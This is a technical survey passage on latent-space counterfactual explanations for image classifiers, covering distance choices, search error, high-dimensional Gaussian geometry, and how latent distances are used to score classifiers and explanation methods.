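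Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, call their version Counterfactual Attacks. The method uses gradient ascent on the latent code to raise the classifier's output until it reaches a target. This is nearly the same search as Latent-CF's, but for portraits it uses StyleGAN3, a much stronger generator. They argue that λ is hard to choose for images and that penalised methods don't guarantee the desired output. The worked example supports both points. But without a distance term, the search has no penalty for moving far from the starting code. Some of their portraits also inverted poorly.

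Clarity, by Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, does put the distance in the latent space. It also changes the classifier. Instead of explaining an existing image classifier, it trains a group of classifiers directly on the codes of a VAE and averages their losses:

min over z:  average loss of the classifiers + λ d(z, z₀)

The distance d is probably L1, the sum of the absolute differences between entries. The paper names L1 for its experiments on pixels and on REVISE, and names no other distance for the latent experiments. The nearest code under L1 can differ from the nearest under L2. In the worked example, the code with the smallest L1 distance is (0, 2.5), which changes only the more influential entry. Its L2 distance is also 2.5, compared with 2 for the code that minimises L2.

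Clarity sets λ to 0.001, which is equivalent to weighting the classification loss by 1,000, so the distance term probably has little influence. In the pixel and REVISE experiments, larger values of λ prevented the search from reaching the new label. Theobald and co-authors also tried both kinds of distance in a version of REVISE. They saw little difference on handwritten digits, and they called their comparison on portraits preliminary because it covered only a few pictures. Clarity's latent classifiers were about 96% accurate on digits, compared with 99% for classifiers trained on the images. The method therefore makes the search smoother but the classifier less accurate, and it can't explain a classifier that someone else has already trained.

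The newest of these methods, PLACE, was introduced by Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*. It minimises a weighted sum of four terms. The first two are the L2 distance between the codes and the LPIPS distance between the images. The third is a hinge-type loss that becomes zero when the new label's probability reaches 0.55. The fourth is lower for codes that are more probable for the new label according to a normalizing flow, a network that can calculate probability densities exactly.

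On handwritten digits, PLACE found more probable codes than REVISE and Clarity, but its L2 distance was larger, at 15.97 against about 13.8 for each of the others. Finding a typical example of the new class can require going further than the nearest label change. On smiling portraits, REVISE's codes were the most probable of the three, but its images were by far the least realistic on a standard measure and the furthest from the originals on LPIPS. This casts doubt on the probability term, since a probable code can still produce a poor image.

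Recent work also applies latent search to larger generators. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) searches the latent space of pretrained diffusion models and related rectified flow models, and relies on these models to keep the resulting images realistic.

### Why the distance found is only an upper bound

If a search finds a code at a distance of 3 that changes the label, the true minimum is at most 3, but the search does not rule out a closer code. Zhao and colleagues say this about their own method, and it also applies to the gradient methods. Establishing a lower bound would require proving that every code within some radius keeps the original label, and none of these methods provides such a proof. If the classifier is linear in the latent space, however, the nearest code can be calculated exactly.

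A gradient search can miss the nearest code because it only uses the slope at its current position. Suppose the score is z₁ + z₂² − 4 and the search again starts from (0, 0). The nearest codes with a score of zero are about (0.5, 1.87) and (0.5, −1.87), at a distance of 1.94. But the gradient at every point on the z₁ axis points along that axis, so gradient ascent goes straight to (4, 0), about twice the minimum distance. Adding a distance penalty doesn't help, because its gradient on the axis also points along the axis. If the search starts from (0, 0.01), it reaches the boundary at a distance of about 2.7, so a tiny difference in the code that inversion produces can change the measured distance considerably.

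Real classifiers also have local minima, where a search can get stuck, as inversion can. Theobald and co-authors moved in a straight line between the codes of two digits and plotted the probability of the second label for 50 image classifiers. The probability stayed near 0, jumped, and then stayed near 1. Some curves rose and fell several times. The flat parts have almost no slope for a search to follow, and each temporary peak can trap it. When they used their version of REVISE to turn a 3 into an 8, it spent more than 200 steps at such a peak and ended with an unrealistic image. For classifiers trained on the codes instead of images, the curves rose smoothly and steadily.

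The choice of optimiser also affects the measured distance. Goldwasser and Hooker used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each entry's step by the recent size of its gradient. In the worked example, Adam would move both entries equally and cross the boundary at about (1.43, 1.43), a distance of 2.02 instead of 2. For a linear score with hundreds of entries and normally distributed weights, the path would be about 25% longer than the shortest one.

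Finally, the distance depends on when the search stops. The table shows the distance to each method's target in the worked example, assuming that the search moves straight towards the boundary and that the logistic function converts the score to a probability.

| Method | Distance in the objective | Target probability | Distance in the example | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Between images | 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
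| Latent-CF | None | 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| PLACE | Between codes and between images | 0.55 | 2.04 | 4.16 |
| Counterfactual Attacks, on portraits | None | 0.75 | 2.22 | 4.93 |
| Clarity | Between codes | 0.99 | 2.92 | 8.52 |

Stopping at 0.99 instead of 0.5 more than doubles the squared distance, even though the classifier and the original image are the same. A higher target may well give a clearer picture of the new class, but the distance no longer measures how far away the label change is. An easy way to reduce this error is to move back along the straight line from the final code towards z₀ and keep the closest point that still has the new label. In the worked example, this recovers the true minimum of 2. It doesn't help when the search went in the wrong direction, as with the curved boundary.

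Failed searches cause a different problem because they give no bound. Clarity stops after a maximum number of steps, and Goldwasser and Hooker recommend doing the same, partly to exclude counterfactuals that are unrecognisably far from the original. Averaging only the successful searches then leaves out the images that were hardest to change, so the average is too low. Flat regions and local minima have the opposite effect because they make the distances from successful searches too large. Both errors can differ between classifiers, so a classifier may appear to need larger changes only because it is harder to search.

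## What squared L2 distance assumes about the latent space

The main justification for measuring a latent change by its squared L2 length is that, if Gaussian noise disturbs the original code, the nearest code that changes the label is also the most likely one.

### From Gaussian noise to squared distance

Suppose noise adds a perturbation Δ to a code of n numbers, and each entry of Δ is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². The probability density of the whole perturbation is the product of the densities of its entries:

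p(Δ) = (2πσ²)^(−n/2) · exp(−(Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²) / 2σ²)

Taking logarithms gives

log p(Δ) = constant − ‖Δ‖² / 2σ²

The log-density of a perturbation falls linearly with its squared L2 length. The shortest perturbation that changes the label therefore has the highest density of all those that change it, whatever the value of σ.

The derivation also explains the weight λ in the penalised formula. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the new label. With this loss and λ = 2σ², the formula is minimised by the code with the highest product of noise density and label probability. A λ of 10 then corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2 per entry, more than twice that of a standard Gaussian prior.

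However, the result depends on the kind of noise. Noise with a different variance in each direction would give a weighted distance. Gaussian noise with equal variances makes all steps of the same length equally likely, even if one slightly darkens a wall and another replaces the person in front of it. A likely perturbation can therefore change the image in a way that looks large to a viewer.

### Noise that preserves the prior

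Adding noise to codes from a standard Gaussian prior raises the variance of each entry from 1 to 1 + σ², so the noisy codes no longer follow the prior. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, correct for this by shrinking the result:

z′ = (z₀ + εδ) / √(1 + ε²)

Here δ is a fresh draw from the prior and ε is the noise strength. Each entry of z₀ + εδ has variance 1 + ε², and dividing by √(1 + ε²) brings the variance back to 1. As ε grows from near zero to very large values, z′ changes from almost the original code to an almost unrelated one.

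For a given z₀, the noisy code z′ has a Gaussian distribution with mean z₀/√(1 + ε²) and variance ε²/(1 + ε²) in each entry. Its log-density falls with the squared distance from this mean rather than from z₀. The mean is z₀ shrunk by a proportion d = 1 − 1/√(1 + ε²), called the decay factor, which is 0.106 for ε = 0.5 and 0.293 for ε = 1.

Decay can change which code with a different label is nearest. Suppose a code is the number 2, and the label changes below 1.2 and above 2.5. The nearest label change is at 2.5. With ε = 1, decay shrinks the code to 1.41, and the nearest label change is then at 1.2. Ordinary latent distance is the limit for very weak noise, where decay disappears.

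Buzhinsky and colleagues report distances as a scaled norm, ‖Δ‖/√n, which makes them easier to compare across latent spaces with different numbers of dimensions, n. When n is large, a vector drawn from the prior has a scaled norm of about 1. In 512 dimensions, a scaled norm of 0.1 is an L2 length of 2.26.

### The geometry of a 512-dimensional prior

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
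| Length of a typical code | √512 | 22.6 |
| Standard deviation of that length | about 1/√2 | 0.7 |
| Distance between two independent codes | √(2 × 512) | 32 |
| Length of their midpoint | √(512/2) | 16 |

The squared length of a code is the sum of its 512 squared entries, which average 1 each. With so many entries, the sum varies little, so nearly all codes lie in a thin shell about 22.6 from the origin. The difference between two independent codes has variance 2 in each entry, so they are usually about 32 apart. Their midpoint has variance ½ in each entry, so it usually lies about 16 from the origin.

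A length of 16 is more than nine standard deviations below the typical length. Fewer than one code in 10²¹ is that short, so the generator was trained on practically none. The straight line between two typical codes passes through this nearly empty region inside the shell. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) describes the same effect in 100 dimensions, where the length falls from 10 to 7, and shows images from a small GAN that are worse near the middle of straight paths.

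A short step at right angles to a typical code keeps its length close to typical. A step of 2 increases the length only to 22.7, but a step of 10 increases it to 24.7, about three standard deviations above the typical length.

The prior's density is highest at the origin, but almost no codes lie near it because the shell has a vastly larger volume. The same is true of the noise. With ε = 0.5, a random perturbation has a length of about 10. A particular perturbation of length 2 has about 10¹⁰⁴ times the density of one of length 10, but the noise almost never produces one that short. "Likeliest" in the justification therefore means "highest density", and most random label changes happen much further away.

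Latent distance also doesn't determine how often noise changes the label. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 1 from the shrunken code. With ε = 0.5, about 1.3% of random perturbations cross it. If the other label occupies only a tiny region whose nearest point is also at a distance of 1, random noise will almost never reach it.

Decay adds a further complication because it shortens the code. With ε = 1, a code of length 22.6 shrinks to 16, as short as the midpoint between two codes. Random noise then adds a perturbation, also about 16 long and nearly at right angles to the shrunken code, which restores the length to 22.6. A search for the shortest label-changing perturbation adds much less, so its result can stay far inside the shell. The noise model therefore preserves the prior for random draws, but not for the code that the search selects. However, Buzhinsky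 and his co-authors found that the images from their shrunken codes still looked close to the originals, so their generators handled short codes well.

### Angles and spherical paths

Some methods compare or move codes by angle to stay within the shell. White proposed replacing straight paths with spherical interpolation:

z(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) z₁ + sin(tθ) z₂] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the two codes, and t goes from 0 to 1. Independent codes are nearly at right angles, as *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) notes. The halfway point is then about (z₁ + z₂)/√2, with a length of 22.6 instead of 16.

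Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, compared straight and spherical paths using the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 2.1. They inverted photographs into latent codes, formed 1,250 pairs of codes, each pair from a single class, and generated images from points along the paths between them. A separate classifier recognised the class in 3.92% of images from straight paths and 64.6% of those from spherical paths.

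Keeping codes on a sphere doesn't necessarily change which one is nearest. If two codes both have length R and the angle between them is θ, their squared L2 distance is 2R²(1 − cos θ), which grows with θ. L2 distance and angle therefore rank codes of equal length identically, but they can disagree when lengths differ. For example, PGAN produces identical images from a code z and its double 2z. The two codes have the same direction, but for a typical 512-number z they are 22.6 apart in L2.

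Length may also matter little in autoencoders, which often represent an image as a grid of low-dimensional vectors. In *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) swapped either the lengths or the directions of these vectors between images of the same class. Swapping the lengths barely changed the decoded image, while swapping the directions changed it almost as much as replacing the whole code. But the lengths varied by only about 16% to 23% around their average, so swapping them was probably a much smaller step in L2 than swapping the directions.

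A typical length doesn't guarantee a usable code. Bodin and his co-authors tried a code with the most likely length but all its entries equal, and generation failed. The all-zero code, which has the highest density, failed too. They also found that some codes recovered by inversion reproduced a photograph well but failed a statistical test of whether their entries looked Gaussian. Paths between such codes often gave poor images.

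### The density of a code and the density of its image

Even a probable code need not give a probable image, because the generator can stretch some regions of the latent space more than others. If no two codes give the same image and the generator is smooth, *Refining Deep Generative Models via Discriminator Gradient Flow* (2020) gives the relation

density of image g(z) = density of code z / √det(JᵀJ)

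where J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the code. The square root measures how much the generator expands a small volume around z. If it stretches one region 10% more than another in each of 512 directions, the image density there is lower by a factor of about 10²¹, even if the codes are equally probable.

A high image density does not guarantee a realistic image either. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched diffusion models for images of unusually high density and found blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling never returned such images. Density can still help identify bad codes, since *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2024) found that codes with low scores on its latent density measure often gave distorted or blurred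 images. The evidence therefore supports avoiding improbable codes more than it supports seeking the most probable one.

### Many small changes or one large change

Under squared L2, a hundred changes of 0.1 cost the same as one change of 1. Other distances treat these two cases differently.

| Distance | One change of 1 | 100 changes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 1 | 10 |
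| L1.5 | 1 | 2.15 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 |
| L∞ (largest change) | 1 | 0.1 |

L1 favours changes in few coordinates. Wachter and colleagues preferred it for tabular data because explanations that change few variables are easier for people to understand. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) gives another reason: if a person can change each feature independently, the total effort is the sum of the separate efforts.

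These reasons apply to coordinates such as income or loan duration, which mean something on their own, as a single entry in a latent code often doesn't. A standard Gaussian prior is the same in every direction, so it doesn't tie smiles to one coordinate and hair colour to another. L2 distance stays the same when the axes are rotated, but L1 distance can change. A step with an L2 length of 1 has an L1 length of 1 if it follows an axis, but 1.41 if it points halfway between two axes. L1 therefore favours changes along the axes, which may be arbitrary directions unless training has aligned them with visible attributes.

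Changing a few latent coordinates can also alter much of the image. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) shows that searching the latent space doesn't guarantee sparse changes to the input. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) penalises pixel changes directly instead of using a latent space. With L1.5, the changes were sparser than with L2 and fell mainly on the object itself.

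Sparsity can also be measured separately from distance. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* encodes the original and the counterfactual with a separate encoder and computes the Hoyer sparsity of the difference between the two codes. This score is 1 if only one entry changes and 0 if all entries change equally. In a code of 100 entries, the two changes in the table would score 1 and 0, even though their L2 lengths are equal.

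L1 also has a probabilistic justification. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, its log-density falls linearly with L1 length. But as Buzhinsky and colleagues point out, adding Laplace noise to a Laplace-distributed code doesn't give another Laplace-distributed code, so their way of preserving the prior doesn't work here.

### Treating the original and the counterfactual as a pair

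In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) derive a distance by treating the original x and the counterfactual x′ as two correlated draws from the same data distribution, rather than assuming that noise disturbs the original. They object that Wachter's formula treats a counterfactual as a point near the original, without requiring it to come from that distribution.

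In the Gaussian case, each has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the covariance between them is αΣ, with α between 0 and 1. Once x is known, the distribution of x′ is centred on

m = (1 − α)μ + αx

and the resulting distance is

(x′ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − m)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance from m, which gives less weight to changes in directions where the data vary more. For example, a change of 5 from m gives a squared distance of 25 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 in one with a standard deviation of 10. The centre m is close to the original when α is close to 1, but when α is 0 it is the average of the data, and the original has no influence.

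For latent codes with a standard Gaussian prior, μ is zero and Σ is the identity matrix, so the distance becomes ‖z′ − αz₀‖². Setting α = 1/√(1 + ε²) gives exactly the noise model of Buzhinsky and his co-authors, including the decay. Adding a penalty on the length of the new code to ordinary squared distance also gives this form, because

‖z′ − z₀‖² + γ‖z′‖² = (1 + γ) ‖z′ − z₀/(1 + γ)‖² + constant

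All three approaches favour codes closer to the origin, so they all have the same problem with short codes. With α = 0.3, one of the values Williams and colleagues used for images, a typical 512-number code would have its centre only 6.8 from the origin.

They tested their distance in four existing methods on four tabular datasets. It raised the share of the counterfactual's five nearest real records that had the desired label in all 16 comparisons, but it also increased the L2 distance from the original in 15. In Wachter's method, for example, the average share rose from 6% to 12% on income data and from 18% to 42% on rice data. A method that samples from a VAE's latent space reached 100% on the income data and 50% on the rice data with ordinary distances, so searching in a latent space can improve plausibility more than changing the distance does.

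On small pictures of clothing, using L2 distance to turn a bag into a T-shirt added a noisy outline of sleeves, while using the new distance added clear sleeves. Williams and colleagues also describe a version of the new distance for generators with Gaussian latent spaces, but for these pictures they fitted the Gaussian to transformed pixel values.

They also asked people to choose the more satisfying of two explanations, in 1,484 comparisons on three tabular datasets. No method won consistently. On the income data, participants said they chose an explanation because it had more changes or more detail in at least 40 of 573 comparisons, and because it had fewer changes in only 8. On a synthetic medical dataset, however, they significantly preferred a method that minimises changes over one that moves between real records. People don't always find the explanation with the smallest change most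 satisfying, even when every variable has a clear meaning.

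## Using latent distance to score classifiers and explanations

Researchers use latent distances to compare classifiers and to compare explanation methods. For classifiers, they usually treat a larger distance as better, because it suggests that the image must change more before the label changes. For explanation methods, a smaller distance is better, because the counterfactual image stays closer to the original.

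### Latent distance and the accuracy of digit classifiers

Zhao and colleagues took 100 images of handwritten digits from a test set, ten of each digit, and measured how far each image's code had to move before a classifier changed the image's label. They did this for a random forest of five decision trees, which vote on the label, and for LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1998. They also showed some of the altered digits to people, whose answers are in the last two rows of the table.

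| | Random forest | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 90.45% | 98.71% |
| Average latent distance to a label change | 1.24 | 1.61 |
| Share of digits for which this classifier had the larger distance | 22% | 78% |
| "Looks handwritten?" | 88% | 71% |
| "Which is closer to the original?" | 87% | 13% |

Each code has 64 numbers, so two unrelated codes are typically about 11.3 apart. On average, the label changed after about 11% of that distance for the random forest and 14% for LeNet.

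Zhao and his co-authors then trained neural networks with a single hidden layer of 2 to 1,024 neurons, and found that average distance followed a similar trend to test accuracy. The same happened when they varied dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Distance also rose with accuracy across 80 classifiers that differed in layer size, regularisation and amount of training data. They concluded that latent distance can help evaluate a classifier even when no one has labelled the test images.

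However, the definition of latent distance doesn't guarantee that it rises with accuracy. A classifier that calls every image a 3 is right about 10% of the time, but no change to an image will alter its label, so its latent distance is infinite. Less extreme classifiers can also have a larger latent distance than more accurate ones. Suppose a code is a single number from a standard Gaussian and the true class changes at 0. A perfect classifier has its boundary at 0, and codes lie 0.80 from it on average. A classifier with its boundary at 1 is right for only 66% of codes, but the average distance rises to 1.17. The correlation that Zhao and colleagues found may therefore hold only for the kinds of classifier they trained, and someone with no labelled images can't check whether a new classifier is one of those kinds.

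Near-zero distances, which result when inversion changes a digit's label, may also explain part of the gap between LeNet and the random forest. A less accurate classifier probably has more of them. If 10 of the random forest's 100 distances were near zero, its average for the other 90 would be 1.38 instead of 1.24, which would account for more than a third of the gap.

The altered images also gave clues about individual decisions. Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5, for example, changed LeNet's label to 3. Another network distinguished churches from towers with 71.3% accuracy. Its label changed from "church" to "tower" when the search sharpened a roof, narrowed a building or turned a tree into a tower. It labeled a picture of the Eiffel Tower "church" after the search narrowed the tower and turned a woman into a building. These changes are much easier to interpret than speckle, but the researchers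 selected the examples.

### A small test with people

Zhao and colleagues ran a pilot study on 20 randomly chosen digits, two of each. They altered each one twice, once to fool the random forest and once to fool LeNet. They then asked people whether each altered digit looked handwritten and which of the two was closer to the original, and collected 13 responses to each question. A share of 87% is impossible with only 13 answers, so there were presumably 13 for each digit, or 260 answers on closeness.

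People chose the random forest's digit as closer to the original 87% of the time, and the random forest also had a smaller average latent distance. In a separate comparison for LeNet, people judged the latent method's changes more natural than those of the fast gradient sign method 78% of the time. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount, as in the photograph that fooled GoogLeNet.

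The pilot suggests that the classifier with the smaller average distance also tended to have less visible changes. With 20 digits and such a large majority, chance is an unlikely explanation. But every comparison was between the same two classifiers, so any other difference between their altered digits could have produced the result. For example, the table shows that LeNet's digits looked handwritten less often, and people may have rejected malformed digits as less similar. The percentages also don't show whether people's choices followed latent distance from digit to digit. If latent distance predicted their judgment, they would have chosen LeNet's version whenever the random forest had the greater distance, which happened for 22% of the digits in the larger test.

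Handwritten digits are also an easy case. They have no background, lighting or texture, so most changes a generator can make are to the strokes. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about photographs.

### Classifiers trained on noisy images

Buzhinsky and colleagues tested five classifiers on three image datasets, including the portrait collection CelebA. Some were trained normally and others on images with added noise, which usually makes a classifier less sensitive to small pixel changes. If latent distance measures robustness in general, the noise-trained classifiers should also require larger latent changes to change their labels.

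LAGS and LARS each average, over many images, the smallest latent distance found that changes the classifier's label. LAGS starts from generated images, which avoids inversion, but those images may differ from real photographs. LARS starts from reconstructions of real images, which are closer to real photographs but include inversion errors. Both scores use the scaled norm, in which a typical latent code has a length of about 1, and both rely on the Gaussian-noise justification for L2 distance.

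On CelebA, an ordinary classifier had a very slightly better latent score than a noise-trained one, 0.0972 against 0.0957. But the noise-trained classifier withstood pixel changes about 3.5 times as large, 0.0143 against 0.0041. Across all the experiments, latent robustness was associated with a classifier's accuracy rather than its robustness to pixel changes, which agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found.

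Buzhinsky and his co-authors found that, at equal latent distances, the moves that changed a noise-trained classifier's label altered the image more than those that changed an ordinary classifier's label. The noise-trained classifier therefore withstood larger changes to the picture, but latent distance did not reflect this. This weakens the defense that the latent score measures a different kind of robustness, one that noise training might not improve because photographs are more likely to differ in pose or lighting than in speckle.

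A likely explanation is that the shortest latent step that changes an ordinary classifier's label is often in a direction where the generator changes the image only slightly. Training with noise makes the classifier ignore some of these slight changes, so the search has to use a direction that changes the image more. If the step needed in that direction is the same length, the latent score stays the same.

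Many of the label-changing moves were also hard to see in the images. Both latent scores are only about 7% of the typical distance between two unrelated codes. So the generator didn't exclude all adversarial examples, although excluding them was one of the original reasons for using it.

### Robustness, accuracy or the generator

A larger latent distance doesn't always mean a better classifier. Zhao and colleagues assume that a small latent step leaves the true class unchanged, but they acknowledge that a large one may change it. If a digit's code has to move by 2 before the true class changes from 3 to 8, a perfect classifier changes its label at 2. A classifier that changes at 1 is too sensitive, and one that changes at 4 has missed a real 8. Scoring by average distance would still rank the one that changes at 4 highest. Zhao and colleagues respond that classifiers needing such large changes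 are still more accurate in practice, and their results support this for digits. A safer score would also record whether the true class had changed when the label did.

The score also depends on the generator's flaws. For example, a portrait generator may produce a smudge near the mouth at certain latent codes, and a classifier may label the smudge as a smile. The search will then find a short distance, even though real photographs may never contain the smudge. Using the same generator for every classifier doesn't remove the problem, because the smudge may affect some classifiers and not others. Buzhinsky and colleagues list such artefacts and search error among the threats to their results.

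Search error can change the ranking of classifiers because the proportion by which it lengthens distances depends on the shape of the boundary. With 64-number codes, random sampling roughly doubles the distance to a flat boundary but hardly affects the distance to one that curves closely around the starting code. Two classifiers with the same true minimum of 1 could therefore score about 2 and 1. The averages for LeNet and the random forest differ by only 30%, so a difference in boundary shape could explain the whole gap or hide a larger one. Inverter accuracy also matters, because Zhao et al. found that adjusting the inverter's code before the search improved the altered images.

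Latent distances from different generators have no common unit. Zhao and colleagues also applied their method to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a separate generator of sentences. Their best sentence classifier was 89% accurate, with an average distance of 0.26, while the random forest for digits was 90% accurate, with an average distance of 1.24. This difference doesn't mean that the sentence classifier was almost five times as fragile, because a step of 1 in the code of a sentence has a different effect from a step of 1 in the code of a digit.

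Dividing by √n corrects only for the number of entries in the code. The random forest's distance of 1.24 becomes a scaled norm of 0.155, which is larger than either score on CelebA, but this does not show that five decision trees classifying digits are more robust than a neural network classifying faces. Even the correction for n can mislead, because some entries may have no effect on the generated image. If 192 of 256 entries have no effect, the nearest label change has the same L2 distance as in a code with only the 64 useful entries, but its scaled norm is half as large.

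Comparisons are therefore safest between classifiers tested with the same generator, starting codes and search. Even then, classifiers can have nearly equal scores although the images changed by very different amounts, as the noise-trained classifiers show.

### Scoring how close an explanation stays to the original

People who design explanation methods use latent distance as evidence that a counterfactual portrait still depicts the same person, or that a counterfactual X-ray still depicts the same patient. They may measure it in a different latent space from the one the method searched, and papers that report "latent space closeness" have used different networks to compute it.

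In Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, the network is the explanation method's own encoder. Their method trains an encoder E and a GAN to redraw an image so that a classifier's output rises or falls by a chosen amount. An altered image x′ of an original x counts as close if

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ < min over m:  ‖E(x′) − E(m)‖

where m ranges over altered versions of all the other originals. Latent space closeness is the percentage of altered images that pass. Because the score only asks which image is nearest, it avoids the problem of units, but it also ignores how far the image has moved. An altered portrait at a distance of 5 from its original passes if the nearest competitor is at 6, and one at a distance of 1 fails if a competitor is at 0.9.

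They also reported face verification, which uses a separate network trained to recognise people in the VGGFace2 face dataset. Two portraits count as the same person if the cosine distance between their feature vectors is below 0.5. This distance depends on the angle between the vectors, not their lengths.

The two scores gave very different results for xGEM, an earlier method by Joshi and co-authors that searches the latent space of a VAE. When xGEM changed whether a face was smiling, 88.2% of its images passed the closeness test, compared with 88.0% for Singla's method. But the face network recognised none of xGEM's portraits as the same person, compared with 85.3% of Singla's. According to Singla and colleagues, xGEM's portraits were blurred versions of the originals, close in latent space but no longer recognisable. They also point out that a VAE explicitly minimises latent distance, so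 the score favours methods that use one.

Their other experiments show less extreme disagreements. Of six attributes they altered, adding or removing a fringe gave the lowest latent closeness, 76.5%, but the highest face verification, 87.3%. When they increased the weight of the GAN's realism loss from 10 to 100 in a test on age, latent closeness rose from 68.0% to 75.3% while face verification fell from 82.7% to 18.0%. A higher closeness score can therefore accompany a much greater loss of identity.

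The score also depends on how varied the images are. On chest X-rays, only 27.9% of the altered images from Singla's method and 2.2% of those from xGEM passed. Chest X-rays resemble each other far more than portraits do, so another patient's altered X-ray can easily be the nearest. Singla and her co-authors also found that their method lost fine details such as the shape of the collar bones. They treated several X-rays of the same patient as different identities.

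Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues introduced DiVE in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021). DiVE looks for several different changes to a VAE's code that alter a classifier's label. During the search, it penalises the L1 length of the latent step and the L1 difference between the images. They then measured latent space closeness using codes from the VGGFace2 face network rather than from the VAE. They compared DiVE with xGEM, Singla's method and xGEM+, a version of xGEM that uses DiVE's autoencoder architecture.

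| Method | Smiling: latent closeness | Smiling: same person | Young: latent closeness | Young: same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xGEM | 88.2% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 0.0% |
| Singla's method | 88.0% | 85.3% | 81.6% | 72.2% |
| xGEM+ | 99.8% | 91.2% | 97.5% | 97.4% |
| DiVE | 98.7% | 97.3% | 99.1% | 98.2% |

The figures for xGEM and Singla's method are identical to those published by Singla and colleagues, who defined latent closeness with their own encoder. The closeness columns therefore probably mix distances from different networks, and only the comparison between xGEM+ and DiVE is safe. Each of those two methods does better once, and nearly every image passes for both, so the scores barely distinguish them. Face verification is a better basis for comparing all four methods, since both papers used a VGGFace2 network for it.

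Rodríguez and colleagues also presented Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) as a measure of proximity. FID compares the features of two sets of images, and a lower value means that the sets are more alike. For smiling, DiVE scored 29.4 and Singla's method 35.8. But FID doesn't compare each counterfactual with its own original, so pairing the altered portraits with the wrong people's photographs wouldn't change it. FID can show that the portraits look realistic as a group, but checking that each one still resembles its original requires a separate measure.

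They also tested the face network against people, but on attributes rather than closeness. Twenty people looked at altered portraits and said whether an attribute, such as a smile, was present. For the four versions of DiVE, the correlations between the participants' answers and the network's were statistically significant but weak, from 0.17 to 0.25. These weak correlations are a reason not to treat the face network as a substitute for human judgment, even if it recognises people better than their attributes.

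### Closeness scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers using diffusion models had another reason to measure closeness outside the generator, because basic diffusion models have no compact code to compare. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) kept face verification and added the average number of facial attributes changed. Both scores used networks trained on VGGFace2 rather than distances between the generator's own codes.

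Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure closeness in pixels or in the features of a network other than the generator. LPIPS is especially common. *DocVCE* (2025), which explains classifiers of scanned documents, reports it alongside L1 and L2 pixel distance. *LeapFactual* (2025) combines it with SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure, and PSNR, a logarithmic measure of squared pixel error. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* also uses SSIM as a distance. To test a method that follows geodesics, Zaher and colleagues use LPIPS and a version of it based on a more robust network.

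Other papers choose features that suit the images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* reports three pixel distances and the share of portraits that a face-recognition network still recognises. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) adds S³, the similarity of two images in the features of a network trained without labels. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes each portrait by 40 attributes and measures how few of them change, rather than distance as such. *CLEAR* (2026) also reports S³ and identity preservation, although its method works in a latent space.

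An outside network measures every method in the same space, including methods that have no latent space, and also captures any change that inversion introduced. But scores from different papers are still not on a common scale. LPIPS values, for example, depend on the network that supplies the features. *LeapFactual* uses a small one called SqueezeNet, and another network may give the same pair of images a different score.

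None of these scores can identify a good explanation by itself, because a method that returns the original image unchanged has perfect closeness. In *Looking in the mirror* (2025), REVISE and another older method had the best L1, LPIPS and FID scores even though they sometimes failed to converge. All three scores also tended to rank the methods in the same order, so reporting them together adds less evidence than it seems to. Identity scores can mislead in a similar way. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, the older method kept the person recognisable in 95.1% of cases, slightly more often than the new one, but a face detector failed significantly more often on the older method's images.

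*Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains detectors of faked images, concludes that FID, SSIM and LPIPS are each best at an intermediate value. No difference means the method has changed nothing, and a very large difference means it has destroyed the image. Any method can also improve its closeness scores by editing less. The paper therefore varies each method's editing strength and plots COUT against FID. COUT is higher when a small part of the change is enough to switch the classifier's prediction, so the method with the higher COUT at the same FID is better. This is fairer than comparing single scores, though two methods with equal FID can still differ in how closely each image resembles its own original.

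## How the generator turns equal latent steps into unequal image changes

Two latent steps of the same length can change an image by very different amounts. One may turn a head, while the other leaves the face looking the same. The amount depends on how sensitive the generator's output is to changes in the latent code, which varies with the step's direction and starting point.

### The Jacobian and the pullback metric

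For a small step δ from a code z, the image changes by approximately Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the code. Each column of J gives the change in every pixel value per unit change in one entry of the code. The squared L2 length of the image change is then

‖g(z + δ) − g(z)‖² ≈ ‖Jδ‖² = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ

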